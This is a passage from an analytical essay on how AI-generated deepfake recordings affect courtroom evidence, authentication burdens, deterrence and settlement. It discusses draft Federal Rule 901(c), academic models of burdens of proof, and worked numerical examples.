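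Diamantis and colleagues conclude that juries must be relying on more than the witness's manner. Cross-examination and other evidence show whether a story holds together, and the same methods work on recordings. In their example, two cars collide at a junction, and a bystander filming her dog happens to catch the traffic light in the background. She did not see the crash, but she produces her phone and testifies that the video is unchanged. Anyone could have generated that video from a text prompt, but it is believable because a stranger to the dispute has no motive to fake it and lie under oath.

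The bystander's testimony supplies a new likelihood ratio to replace the one the recording has lost. In the $100,000 dispute with free, undetectable fakes, every claimant has a recording and p is 0.5. Suppose that 60% of true claimants and 6% of false ones can find a disinterested person to vouch for their recording. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises p to 0.91, about what it was with a recording alone before such fakes. The claimant's own testimony would raise p much less, because a false claimant would swear to the recording too.

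Diamantis and colleagues also expect the existing authentication rule to become stricter without amendment, because what would satisfy a reasonable juror depends on what jurors know. Prosecutors could once convince a jury that a recorded confession was authentic by letting it compare the voice with the defendant's. Once anyone can clone a voice, that comparison proves little, and the prosecution will need something more. If jurors come to doubt recordings in general, Diamantis and colleagues think the jury is doing its job.

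### Tools that judges already have

Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk at Stanford by the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, who has argued since 2020 that existing rules are sufficient. Lawyers can already challenge where a file came from, who has handled it and whether it has changed. Judges can also read the current rules more strictly. Some already refuse to let a witness authenticate a video unless the witness was at the scene, while most accept somebody who merely recognises the defendant. Pfefferkorn suggests that more judges could take the stricter view. (Footage from an unattended camera would still need someone to vouch for the system.)

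Pfefferkorn also argues that there is not yet much for a new rule to stop. In January 2026, the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules surveyed federal judges. Of more than 900 who replied, 98% had never had a deepfake challenge in their court. Fifteen had, and only five of them thought rule changes were worth considering. Pfefferkorn knows of no case in which a lawyer knowingly offered a deepfake, and thinks the main reason is that lawyers would risk their licences by doing so.

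The survey is good evidence that disputes over deepfakes are rare in federal court. It is much weaker evidence that the fakes themselves are rare, because a judge hears a challenge only when somebody suspects a fake and the case has not already settled. The threat to lawyers' licences does not deter a client who gives a fake to an unsuspecting lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer. The few attempts Pfefferkorn mentions came from people representing themselves, and judges rejected those fakes on familiar grounds. Diamantis and colleagues cite a British custody case in which a mother used faked audio to make her former husband seem dangerous. Private disputes of this kind are probably a better place to look for fakes than federal trials.

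### Deterrence when some of the proof is false

Another defence of the present system is that a trial can serve its purpose even if one of the parties successfully deceives the court. Sanchirico (2004) argues in *Evidence Tampering* that the main purpose of trials is to influence what people do long before anyone sues.

A manufacturer may have to choose between a safe and an unsafe design. The unsafe one is more likely to produce damaging test reports, which the manufacturer may later want to shred. Shredding takes effort and risks prosecution, and someone may have kept a copy. A manufacturer who foresees this has a reason to choose the safe design, even if the shredding would work and no court would learn of it. Sanchirico compares the effort and risk of tampering to a secretly paid tax on bad conduct.

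A rule change can even improve deterrence while making verdicts less accurate. In Sanchirico's example, half the population behaves badly, and courts wrongly clear 25% of bad actors and wrongly hold 25% of good ones liable. A change in the rules cuts the first error rate to 18% and raises the second to 30%. Behaving badly now raises the chance of liability by 52 percentage points instead of 50, so more people behave well. If two-thirds of the population now behaves well, courts decide 26% of cases wrongly, up from 25%.

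The tax exists only if bad conduct makes evidence more expensive to present, as in Sanchirico's earlier model of costly signals. In the example of the regulated firms, compliance was worthwhile only as long as faking proof of it cost more than $120,000. If AI makes forgery almost free, nearly all of that $120,000 has to come from expected punishment. A penalty equivalent to a $1 million loss for the firm would require the authorities to catch at least 12% of forgers. If they caught only 2%, the penalty would have to be equivalent to a $6 million loss. If nobody can detect the fakes, no punishment can create the tax, and the argument fails.

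Who tampers with the evidence also matters. In Sanchirico's worked example, a defendant destroys documents, so the cost falls on the person whose conduct the law is meant to change. In the $100,000 dispute, the fabricators are claimants, whose costs may discourage false claims but do nothing directly to make defendants behave better.

A second part of Sanchirico's argument holds up better. Courts let parties prove their case with almost any kind of evidence, which makes it harder to know what to tamper with, even if it looks wasteful. Sanchirico compares this to sending out several identical coaches so that assassins don't know which one carries the queen. If only one document could establish liability, a defendant would need to destroy only that document. If any ten out of twenty kinds of evidence would do, the defendant might have to destroy as many as eleven.

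This freedom lets a dishonest claimant choose whichever kinds of evidence are easiest to fake, but it also means the claimant cannot be sure which other records will turn up. A phone company's log or a stranger's video could contradict the fake. Deterrence therefore depends increasingly on records that neither party controls.

### Whether jurors will adjust correctly

Cheng's model requires fact-finders to rely on a base rate instead of their own eyes and ears, which they may not do. Cheng cites a 2021 study by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, which found that people cannot reliably detect deepfakes and overestimate their ability to do so. Suppose a fifth of recordings are fake, and a juror who knows this expects to spot nine fakes in ten. When a recording seems genuine, the juror will put the chance that it is fake at about 2%. If the juror in fact cannot tell fake recordings from real ones,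 the chance is still 20%. Jurors who overestimate their ability to spot fakes will therefore underestimate the chance that a recording is fake, even if they know the right base rate.

Cheng concedes that jurors may misjudge recordings at first, but answers that they make comparable mistakes elsewhere, such as trusting eyewitness identifications too much. Courts generally respond to that problem with cross-examination and expert witnesses, and occasionally with a warning to the jury. But the eyewitness example fits this position poorly because, as Cheng acknowledges in a footnote, New Jersey's highest court in 2011 required both jury instructions on eyewitness reliability and a hearing before the judge. After decades of research on the problem, that court had evidently stopped expecting jurors to adjust unaided.

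Diamantis and colleagues accept that the present is a "bumpy period" in which fakes are multiplying faster than public awareness of them. They expect awareness to catch up, as it did with false claims on the internet, and point out that news mentions of deepfakes are doubling every year. But people can know that deepfakes exist without knowing how many of the recordings offered in lawsuits are fake. Litigants have stronger motives to deceive than most people who post videos, so everyday experience is a poor guide to the rate of fakes in court, which nobody has measured.

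### What correct adjustment costs

Even perfect adjustment leaves some honest people worse off. In the example with free fakes, 40% of true claimants have no disinterested witness to vouch for their recording. A fact-finder who adjusts correctly gives them a p of about 0.3, because most claimants in that position are lying. An honest claimant in that position used to settle for $90,000 and now gets about $30,000.

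Averaging over all claimants shows how much of the old system's value the vouching witnesses restore.

| $100,000 dispute | A defendant who did wrong pays, on average | An innocent defendant pays, on average | Saved by behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings hard to fake | $81,000 | $9,000 | $72,000 |
| Free fakes, nobody to vouch | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Free fakes, disinterested witnesses vouch for some | $66,500 | $33,500 | $33,000 |

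The witnesses recover a little under half of the lost deterrence. The true loss is larger, because the first row leaves out any witnesses who would have been available then too. The result depends heavily on the assumed 60% and 6%, but the pattern would hold for any plausible figures. Adjustment works well for events that strangers saw or that left records with a bank or phone company, but it does little for a threat made in a private call, where a recording used to be valuable because there was no other witness.

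Diamantis and colleagues would presumably reply that such a claimant is in the same position as everyone before recording devices existed, and that courts functioned then. That is true, but for much of that time courts refused to let the parties themselves testify and relied heavily on sealed documents. Courts have weighed one interested party's word against another's for a much shorter period, and for most of that period a recording has sometimes been available to settle the matter.

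The philosopher Regina Rini, whose work Diamantis and colleagues discuss, thinks recordings also help keep testimony honest, because people who might be on camera have a reason not to lie. If she is right, courts would be shifting their trust to witnesses just as witnesses became less trustworthy. Diamantis and colleagues answer that people relied on testimony long before there were cameras.

### Whose word counts

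Relying on people's word instead of recordings favours those whom judges and jurors already believe, a problem Cheng raises and finds more troubling than deepfakes themselves. Members of marginalised groups may be believed less often from the start, and in a polarised society jurors may not agree on whom to trust at all. Police body cameras spread partly because many people did not trust officers' testimony, so relying on people's word again would undo some of what the cameras achieved.

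Suppose a fact-finder treats one claimant's word as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another's, equally honest, as evidence with a ratio of 1.5. With a prior of 0.5 and no recording, p is 0.8 for the first claimant and 0.6 for the second, a difference of $20,000 in settlement. If each also has a trusted recording with a ratio of 9, p rises to 0.97 and 0.93, and the difference falls to about $4,000. Trusted recordings therefore offset most of the effect of the prejudice, and claimants lose that protection when fact-finders adjust by discounting recordings.

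Technology may not restore trust in recordings evenly. Some cameras attach a provenance record, a signed account of where a file came from and how it has changed. Pfefferkorn warns that if such cameras cost $9,000, jurors may learn to doubt recordings from ordinary phones, and poorer litigants will find it harder to be believed. Cheng does not think evidence law can solve the underlying problem of whom people trust. Even if that is true, rules can affect how often a case depends on it by setting what a party with an ordinary phone must show before a court will accept a recording as genuine.

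## Who should have to prove that a recording is genuine

Any authentication rule includes a default, which is what the fact-finder assumes about an item until someone proves otherwise. Overcoming that default costs money, so the choice of default determines which side has to pay.

Courts could assign the burden of proving that a recording is genuine in three main ways. The light-showing rule, which American federal courts use now, admits a recording once the proponent offers modest support for it, and the opponent then has to discredit it. A two-step rule requires the opponent to produce evidence of fakery first, and only then must the proponent convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. A corroboration rule keeps a recording out until the proponent backs it up with independent evidence.

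Canada also places a light burden on the party offering a recording. According to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), federal law and many provincial statutes presume that electronic evidence is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. A phone stores a fake as reliably as a genuine recording, and Kelly Friedman, a litigator whom Mach interviewed, thinks many deepfakes would pass that test easily.

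### Who pays under each default

Suppose verification costs $15,000, though real expert fees vary widely. For that sum, a proponent can always authenticate a genuine recording and an opponent can always expose a fake. No amount of money can authenticate a fake or discredit a genuine recording. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 recordings are fake, as happens when a quarter of the claimants without a recording fabricate one.

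If a $10,000 claim rests on a genuine recording that would cost $15,000 to authenticate, even a plaintiff who is certain to win would lose $5,000 under the corroboration rule, and so abandons the claim. Under the light-showing rule, the plaintiff testifies about the call and the recording is admitted. If the recording is fake, the corroboration rule keeps it out, but under the light-showing rule the defendant would have to spend $15,000 to avoid paying $10,000, and so pays. When a dispute is worth less than the cost of verification, the side that would have to pay for verification gives up, even if it is in the right.

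Results under the two-step rule depend on what the judge accepts as evidence of fakery. If a sworn denial is enough, opponents will deny all 20 fakes, and some will also lie about genuine recordings. At a false denial rate of 30%, they would deny 24 of the 80 genuine ones. If the judge requires an expert's report, only the opponents of fakes can get one.

| Rule | Who pays in 100 disputes over $100,000 | Total | Fakes that succeed in 100 disputes over $10,000 | Genuine recordings lost in those disputes |
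|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light showing | Opponents of 20 fakes | $300,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Two steps, sworn denial is enough | Proponents of 24 genuine recordings | $360,000 | 0 | 24 |
| Two steps, expert report needed | Opponents of 20 fakes | $300,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Corroboration | Proponents of 80 genuine recordings | $1,200,000 | 0 | 80 |

The totals assume that every dispute goes to trial. A two-step rule works much like the light-showing rule if its first step is hard to meet, but if the first step is easy, opponents can require corroboration whenever they like. In the small disputes, the easy version keeps out more genuine recordings than fakes.

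*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains in general terms why the totals differ so much. In its model, both sides know the truth and either can pay to prove it. The side with the burden pays for proof when it is right and gives up when it is wrong, while the other side spends nothing. The average cost of a burden is therefore the chance that the side carrying it is right, multiplied by that side's cost of proof. That comes to 0.8 × $15,000, or $12,000 per recording, if proponents carry the burden, and 0.2 × $15,000, or $3,000, if opponents do.

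On this reasoning, proponents should carry the burden only if exposing a fake costs more than $60,000, four times as much as authenticating a genuine recording. If half of all recordings were fakes, however, the burden would belong on whichever side could prove its point more cheaply. And if fakes left no trace, opponents could not expose them at any price, so putting the burden on opponents would let in every fake. The light-showing rule is the cheapest default only while fakes are fairly rare and experts can catch them.

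Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that courts should decide how strong the evidence must be by considering how the requirement affects people's behavior before any dispute. They should weigh how much harmful conduct a change in the requirement would deter against how much legitimate conduct it would discourage. The best threshold is not necessarily "more likely than not".

By that test, the better rule for undetectable fakes in the $100,000 dispute depends on how many genuine recordings can be corroborated. Under the light-showing rule, with a fifth of recordings fake, a defendant who did wrong pays $68,450 on average and an innocent one pays $24,050, so behaving well saves $44,400. If a corroboration rule keeps out every fake and every genuine recording can pass, at a cost of $15,000 each, a claimant with a recording settles for $82,500 and behaving well saves $66,000. If only 60%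 of genuine recordings can pass, because the other honest claimants have nothing to corroborate theirs with, behaving well saves about $24,000. The corroboration rule does better than the light-showing rule only when more than about six in seven genuine recordings can pass.

### What deterrence costs honest claimants

Courts apply the same tests to true and false claims, so making false claims more expensive usually makes true ones more expensive too. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, study this problem in the division of an estate that is too small to pay all its creditors. Each creditor decides how much to claim, paying a certain amount per dollar to support the true part of the claim and at least as much per dollar to support the false part. Creditors claim exactly what they are owed if each additional true dollar claimed brings in at least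 what it costs to support, and each additional false dollar brings in no more than it costs to support.

Suppose an estate of $100,000 has two creditors, with true claims of $80,000 and $60,000. The court divides it using the Talmud's contested garment rule, under which each extra dollar claimed adds 50 cents to the award. Honest claims would bring the creditors $60,000 and $40,000. If supporting a true dollar costs 10 cents and supporting a false one costs 30 cents, each false dollar makes a profit of 20 cents. Both creditors therefore claim the whole estate, receive $50,000 each, and spend a combined $32,000 supporting their claims.

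If the court scrutinises claims more closely and both rates double, a false dollar costs 60 cents and brings in 50, so the creditors claim only what is true. Together they spend $28,000, twice what the same claims would have cost to prove at the old rates. If the rates rose until a true dollar cost more than 50 cents to prove, the creditors would start claiming less than they are owed.

Zumer and colleagues show that, with two creditors, the contested garment rule encourages honesty over the widest range of costs. The proportional rule, which courts use most, cannot guarantee honesty if proving a true claim costs anything. When one creditor claims nearly the whole estate and the other claims very little, the last dollar the large creditor claims brings in almost nothing, so even a small cost of proof makes it not worth claiming.

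The model does not include recordings or forged documents, and its costs rise in proportion to the claim. A flat verification cost falls harder on small claimants, because $15,000 is 15% of a $100,000 claim but 150% of a $10,000 one. To reduce that burden, courts that want a stricter default could apply it only to claims above a certain amount, but fakes would then succeed in smaller disputes, as they do under the light-showing rule.

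### The price of a baseless denial

A defendant who knows that a recording is genuine can still call it fake. If a bare denial is enough to make the plaintiff authenticate the recording, the defendant can add $15,000 to the plaintiff's trial costs for free. In the $100,000 dispute, this widens the settlement range from $70,000–$110,000 to $55,000–$110,000. The denial saves the defendant $15,000 if the defendant can push the plaintiff to the bottom of the range, and $7,500 if the two sides split the savings from settling evenly. The defendant saves this money even if no expert ever examines the recording.

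Under the light-showing rule, a denial creates no such duty and helps only if it persuades the fact-finder. It can also backfire. A federal court in New York overturned a judgment for a defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The case appears in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), which sets out a draft two-step rule for the American federal courts and includes minutes of the committee's debate on it.

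The debate shows that it is unclear how much evidence the draft would require from a party who claims a recording is fake. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, suggested that a criminal defendant might satisfy the first step fairly easily, for instance by swearing not to be the person in the video. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, replied that a simple claim of fakery would not be enough, and that the judge would have to find the defendant's evidence sufficient.

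If a sworn denial is enough to require proof that a recording is genuine, a defendant who lies risks only a perjury charge. That risk is somewhat higher than for most perjury because authenticating the recording helps prove the lie, but nobody authenticates it if the parties settle. If the defendant instead has to buy an expert's report before negotiating, and the two sides split the savings from settling, a baseless denial pays only when the report costs less than $7,500. However, a demanding initial requirement also stops honest defendants who face a fake that leaves no trace. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, asked how such a defendant could meet it. Capra answered that there are other signs of fakery, such as which device a file came from.

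Baseless denials also hurt people who are telling the truth about a fake. In the example of 100 recordings, opponents deny 44 under oath, and 20 of those (45%) are fakes. If opponents lied about only 10% of genuine recordings, they would deny 28, and 71% of those would be fakes. A judge who knew these percentages would take a denial much more seriously in the second case. Once opponents deny more than a quarter of genuine recordings, most of the recordings they deny are genuine.

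Lawyers also face some risk if they baselessly claim that evidence is a deepfake. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* as a law student, notes that professional conduct rules already forbid frivolous arguments, which would include such a claim. Like the threat to lawyers who offer fakes, these rules deter only lawyers.

A more direct remedy is to make the denier pay for authentication if the recording proves genuine. If a plaintiff with a genuine recording recovers the $15,000 authentication cost with probability q, and the parties split the savings from settling equally, a denial changes the settlement by $7,500 × (2q − 1). At q = 0 the denial cuts the payment by $7,500, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0.9 it raises the payment by $6,000. American civil procedure already has a version of this rule. A party who refuses to admit that a document is genuine may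 have to pay the other side's costs of proving it, unless the party had reasonable grounds for the refusal. The plaintiff still has to pay the $15,000 up front.

### When the evidence on both sides cancels out

In the $100,000 dispute, a defendant who answers a genuine recording with an equally strong fake returns p to 0.5. When p was the plaintiff's chance of winning, that saved the defendant $40,000. But under the actual civil rule, a plaintiff who reaches only 0.5 loses, so the fake saves the defendant the full $100,000.

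The defendant can therefore succeed with a less convincing fake than the plaintiff would need, because the plaintiff has to shift the odds in their favor and the defendant only has to bring them back to even. The defendant's fake can be less convincing still when fact-finders are more suspicious of recordings. If a fifth of recordings are fakes and the plaintiff's genuine recording has a likelihood ratio of only 2.8, a counter-recording with a ratio of 2.8 will cancel it.

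Fake evidence that cancels out genuine evidence helps whichever side would win with no evidence, which is not always the defendant. In American civil cases, a borrower who says the debt is already repaid normally has to prove it, so if the lender can produce a fake message that cancels out a genuine receipt, the borrower pays twice. In a criminal case, this kind of fabrication helps the accused, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

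In theory, the burden of proof decides only exact ties, so a fact-finder who starts out thinking the plaintiff's claim is 55% likely to be true, and gets no useful evidence, should find for the plaintiff. In practice, people who cannot tell which of two recordings is real are unlikely to settle on 55%. They are more likely to conclude that the plaintiff has not proved the case, so the burden matters much more than the formula implies.

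The burden of proof also matters when the evidence on authenticity is evenly balanced. Suppose two equally credible experts disagree about whether a recording is genuine. Under the light-showing rule, the jury hears the recording anyway. Under a two-step rule, the recording is excluded at the second step because its proponent has not shown that it is more likely than not genuine. If the plaintiff needed the recording to prove the claim, the plaintiff loses the case. If the recording was the defendant's, say a video of an injured plaintiff playing football, excluding it helps the plaintiff. A stricter default therefore works against whichever party relies more on recordings, whether plaintiff or defendant.

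### Proposals for a stricter default

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed one of the best-known rule changes. *The End of Reality* (2025), from NAPCO, an association of court leaders, quotes their wording. Under their proposal, the party opposing an item of evidence must first show that a jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated it. The item is then admitted only if the party offering it shows that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the opposing party. The ordinary federal rule is more favorable to admission, since it lets a judge exclude relevant evidence for unfair prejudice only when that danger substantially outweighs the item's value.

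Unlike a test of authenticity alone, a balancing test considers how much damage a fake would do. Suppose a judge thinks two recordings are each 70% likely to be genuine. One shows the colour of a traffic light that several witnesses also describe, and the other is the only proof of a threat made in a private call. Both pass a more-likely-than-not test. Under the balancing test, the judge could exclude the recording of the threat because a mistake about it would decide the case. But that recording would also be the more valuable of the two if genuine, so the test gives the judge little guidance in the disputes where the ruling matters most.

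In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* (2025), law professor Rebecca Delfino notes that the federal authentication rule does not explicitly address AI fabrication. She argues that judges, not juries, should decide whether possibly fabricated evidence is authentic (Law360, *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Capra said one reason for this is that judges see many cases and can learn from them.

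Whether excluding a suspect recording improves verdicts depends on how jurors would have treated it. In the running example, a genuine recording raises p to 0.9, and a claimant with a fake has a true claim only 10% of the time. If a fifth of recordings are fake, p should be 0.74. A juror who trusts the recording completely puts p at 0.9, which is 0.16 too high, while a juror who never hears of it stays at 0.5, which is 0.24 too low. Exclusion therefore causes a larger error than complete trust, unless more than a quarter of the challenged recordings are fake. If jurors discount recordings correctly, as Cheng expects, exclusion never helps, because it withholds information they could have used.

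A forthcoming article questions whether the people who decide authenticity can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Its abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), describes this ability as an unstated premise of the federal rules. If judges lack that ability, giving them the decision helps only because they can insist on other proof, such as the phone's records or a witness with no stake in the result.

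In *A Break from Reality* (2020), John LaMonaca suggested letting a party request a hearing at which the proponent of a photograph has to corroborate its origin with additional sources. This addresses undetectable fakes better than any rule that relies on examining the file. But a party only has to ask for the hearing, so a baseless request would be even easier to make than a false sworn denial.

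### Draft Rule 901(c)

The American federal courts have studied a two-step rule for several years without adopting it. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI* dates the evidence committee's debate to October 2023. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes a version of Rule 901(c) that the committee considered in November 2024. In May 2025, the committee decided no change was necessary yet. Its May 2026 agenda records work on the subject at six meetings and a draft that the committee had prepared but not approved (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

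Under the May 2026 draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the judge will look into it. The item is then admissible only if its proponent shows the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must normally give notice before trial. The draft also covers items that need no outside proof of authenticity under the present rules, such as newspapers.

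According to the accompanying note, testimony from someone with knowledge of the item will not ordinarily satisfy the second step, because that person may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. This is a large change from the present rule, under which a witness who merely recognises the people in a video can be enough. It would be hard on a plaintiff who recorded a private call and has only their own testimony to support the recording.

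Even if the judge admits an item, the opponent could still tell the jury it is fake. Furman compared this to confessions, where a judge first decides whether the police used coercion and the defendant can then argue the point again to the jury. The proponent may therefore have to prove authenticity twice.

Committee members disagreed about whether courts needed the rule. Some argued that judges have long experience with forgeries and that offering a deepfake as evidence is already a crime. Shapiro said the draft would encourage parties to allege fakery, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The federal defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment. Capra pointed to recent rulings, including one in which a New York appeals court excluded a video and a dissenting judge objected that the majority had reversed the usual burden. In the committee's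 survey of federal judges, 82% of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge said they would require some initial showing before considering one. Many judges might therefore already apply something like the draft's first step. They could not apply the second under the present rules, which set a lower standard for admitting a recording.

The draft also applies only to generative AI. A plaintiff who forges a message with ordinary editing software would need only a light showing that it is genuine, while one who uses an AI tool could face the stricter test. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee's parent body, asked why the two should be treated differently. Capra answered that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect, and worried that covering all forgeries would unsettle the law on, for example, social media posts. But an opponent who can show that a document is fake may not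 be able to show what software made it, and having to prove that would make the first step more expensive.

The committee did not publish the draft in May. Furman noted that few courts had yet faced deepfakes, and that the committee aimed to have a rule ready in case it needed one. Capra and Furman arranged for technical experts and trial lawyers to discuss the draft at a symposium in October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether Rule 901(c) and a companion rule on acknowledged AI output were necessary, and how to make them workable.

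OpenAI and Meta both warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That warning weakens the case for relying on opponents to expose fakes, but it equally weakens the case for requiring strong proof of authenticity from whoever offers a recording. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence rules because of the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The evidence rules advisory committee is due to meet on 15 October 2026, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*.

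In November 2026, Rule 901(c) was still a working draft. The committee cannot publish a proposal for comment until its parent body approves it, and PRIA lists that body's next meeting as 5 January 2027. Furman had told the committee that even a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so one published a year later would probably have to wait until December 2029. Having a finished draft ready saves the time needed to write one, but the committee would still need more than two years to bring the rule into force after deciding that courts needed it.

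## Whether more disputes will settle, and on what terms

The parties to a dispute go to trial when the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the award, exceeds their combined trial costs. AI can widen or narrow that gap and raise or lower those costs, so nobody can tell from theory alone whether more disputes will settle.

### Disagreement and trial costs

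Suppose the plaintiff in the $100,000 dispute, where a trial costs each side $20,000, has a muffled recording. The plaintiff hears an admission in it and puts p, the plaintiff's chance of winning, at 0.9, while the defendant hears small talk and puts p at 0.4. The plaintiff wants at least $70,000 and the defendant will pay at most $60,000, so they go to trial. If both know that the judge will ignore every recording, they both put p at the prior of 0.5 and prefer any settlement between $30,000 and $70,000 to a trial.

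This favours settlement only if the two sides start from the same prior. Suppose that, without the recording, the plaintiff puts p at 0.7 and the defendant puts it at 0.2, so they would go to trial. If both expect the judge to trust a clear recording with a likelihood ratio of 9, their estimates rise to about 0.95 and 0.69, and they can settle for between about $75,500 and $89,200. If judges stop trusting recordings, the estimates return to 0.7 and 0.2 and the case goes to trial.

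Disagreement also grows when nobody knows how a particular judge or jury will treat a recording. The few rulings on alleged deepfakes show "staggeringly inconsistent results", according to Mitchell. In one of them, Huang v. Tesla, the court rebuked Tesla for refusing to admit that a video of Elon Musk was genuine. Tesla had argued that Musk's fame makes him a likely target for deepfakes. A plaintiff can cite that ruling, while a defendant can cite the New York appeals court that excluded a video over a dissent. Examining the file may not resolve the disagreement either. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and AI models recognise synthetic legal evidence, found that some image generators' fakes were substantially easier to detect than others'.

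Suppose p is 0.9 if the fact-finder believes the recording and 0.1 if the fact-finder decides that the plaintiff forged it. A plaintiff who thinks the recording has an 87.5% chance of being believed puts p at 0.8, and a defendant who thinks the chance is 25% puts it at 0.3. That gap is wide enough to send them to trial, and it arises because the fact-finder may hold a suspected forgery against the plaintiff. If a fact-finder who doubted the recording ignored it instead, p would return to 0.5, the two estimates could never differ by more than 0.4, and at these trial costs the parties could always settle.

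Expert fees encourage settlement by making trials more expensive. Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* reports warnings from forensic experts that telling real from fake is becoming nearly impossible without expensive analysis. If each side has to spend another $15,000 on experts at trial, parties who agree that p is 0.5 will settle for anything between $15,000 and $85,000. Even the parties who put p at 0.8 and 0.3 can now settle, for between $45,000 and $65,000.

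In some of those settlements, plaintiffs will accept little because they cannot credibly threaten a trial. A plaintiff facing $35,000 of trial costs can make that threat only if p is at least 0.35, up from 0.2. The pressure is worse in ordinary disputes. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel 2025) cites estimates that common disputes in America cost between $2,754 and $6,370, so a $15,000 expert would cost more than twice as much as everything else in such a dispute.

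AI can also make trials cheaper by helping lawyers research and write. If it halves ordinary legal costs, the settlement range for parties who agree on p = 0.5 narrows to between $40,000 and $60,000. A plaintiff at 0.7 and a defendant at 0.4, who could settle when a trial cost each of them $20,000, no longer can. *AI and the law* (Thompson 2024) predicts more trials for this reason and finds that the same holds under the British rule. For those two parties, halving costs lowers the defendant's maximum offer relative to the plaintiff's minimum demand by $20,000 under the American rule and by $14,000 under the British rule, where they already could not settle.

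Thompson also considers how many disputes will arise. AI should help lawyers write contracts that leave fewer gaps to fight over, but cheaper litigation gives people less reason to fill those gaps in advance. Thompson therefore thinks the effect on contract disputes is uncertain, and expects more litigation over accidents and other torts, where the parties seldom had a contract.

| Estimates of p (plaintiff, defendant) | Trial costs, each side | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
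|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | Settle |
| 0.7, 0.4 | $10,000, with legal costs halved | $60,000 | $50,000 | Trial |
| 0.8, 0.3 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | Trial |
| 0.8, 0.3 | $35,000, with experts | $45,000 | $65,000 | Settle |
| 0.8, 0.3 | $25,000, with experts and legal costs halved | $55,000 | $55,000 | Settle, but only at $55,000 |

Software that forecasts verdicts could reduce disagreement directly. In the model by Gans, a company sells a perfect forecast of what the court will decide. A plaintiff who buys it will show the defendant a favourable forecast and hide an unfavourable one, but a defendant who knows about the purchase can work out what silence means. Both sides therefore end up knowing the result. If they agreed about p from the start, they settle without buying the forecast, since it would only add to their costs. If they disagreed so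 much that they were heading for trial, one of them buys it and they settle. With equal trial costs, the parties at 0.8 and 0.3 would each pay up to $20,000 for the forecast, the amount each would save by avoiding trial. (Gans's proof that exactly one side buys requires the costs to differ.)

A tool that predicts court decisions would struggle with fabricated evidence for now because it would have only a few, contradictory rulings to learn from. Even a perfect tool would predict what the court will decide, which may differ from what happened. If it correctly predicted that a jury would believe fake evidence against a defendant, the defendant would pay to settle sooner.

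Gans's argument about silence also applies to tests of authenticity. If testing a phone cost $50, a plaintiff who refused to have it tested would look guilty of faking evidence. At $15,000, the refusal might only mean the plaintiff cannot afford it.

### When only one side knows whether a recording is real

A plaintiff who offers a recording usually knows whether it is real, and sometimes the defendant does too. Someone accused of making a threat by phone knows whether the call took place, but a company that receives a photograph of a broken product has no firsthand knowledge to check it against.

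A claimant's private knowledge of whether a recording is fake makes bargaining harder only if a trial might expose the fake. Suppose a fifth of recordings are fake and nothing at trial can distinguish them from real ones. Claimants with real and fake recordings then have the same chance of winning, p = 0.74. Knowing that a recording is fake does not help anyone predict the verdict, so the two sides agree on p and settle for $74,000.

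Now suppose a trial exposes two fakes in three, and that fact-finders fully trust any recording that survives. Claimants with a genuine recording win 90% of the time and those with a fake win 30%. After trial costs, going to trial is worth $70,000 to a claimant with a genuine recording and $10,000 to one with a fake.

In Bebchuk's 1984 model, the side that lacks information makes a single offer. Here that is the defendant, who doesn't know which recordings are fake. An offer of $70,000 settles every case. An offer of $10,000 settles only the cases with fakes, and the rest go to trial, where each costs the defendant $110,000. If a fifth of recordings are fake, the low offer costs the defendant an average of $90,000 per case, so the defendant offers $70,000. Claimants with fakes then collect $60,000 more than the $10,000 they would have accepted.

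Once more than 40% of recordings are fake, the low offer of $10,000 becomes cheaper for the defendant. Claimants with fakes accept it, and those with genuine recordings go to trial, so the settlement rate drops from 100% to about 40%. If fakes spread further, the rate rises again because more claimants will take the low offer.

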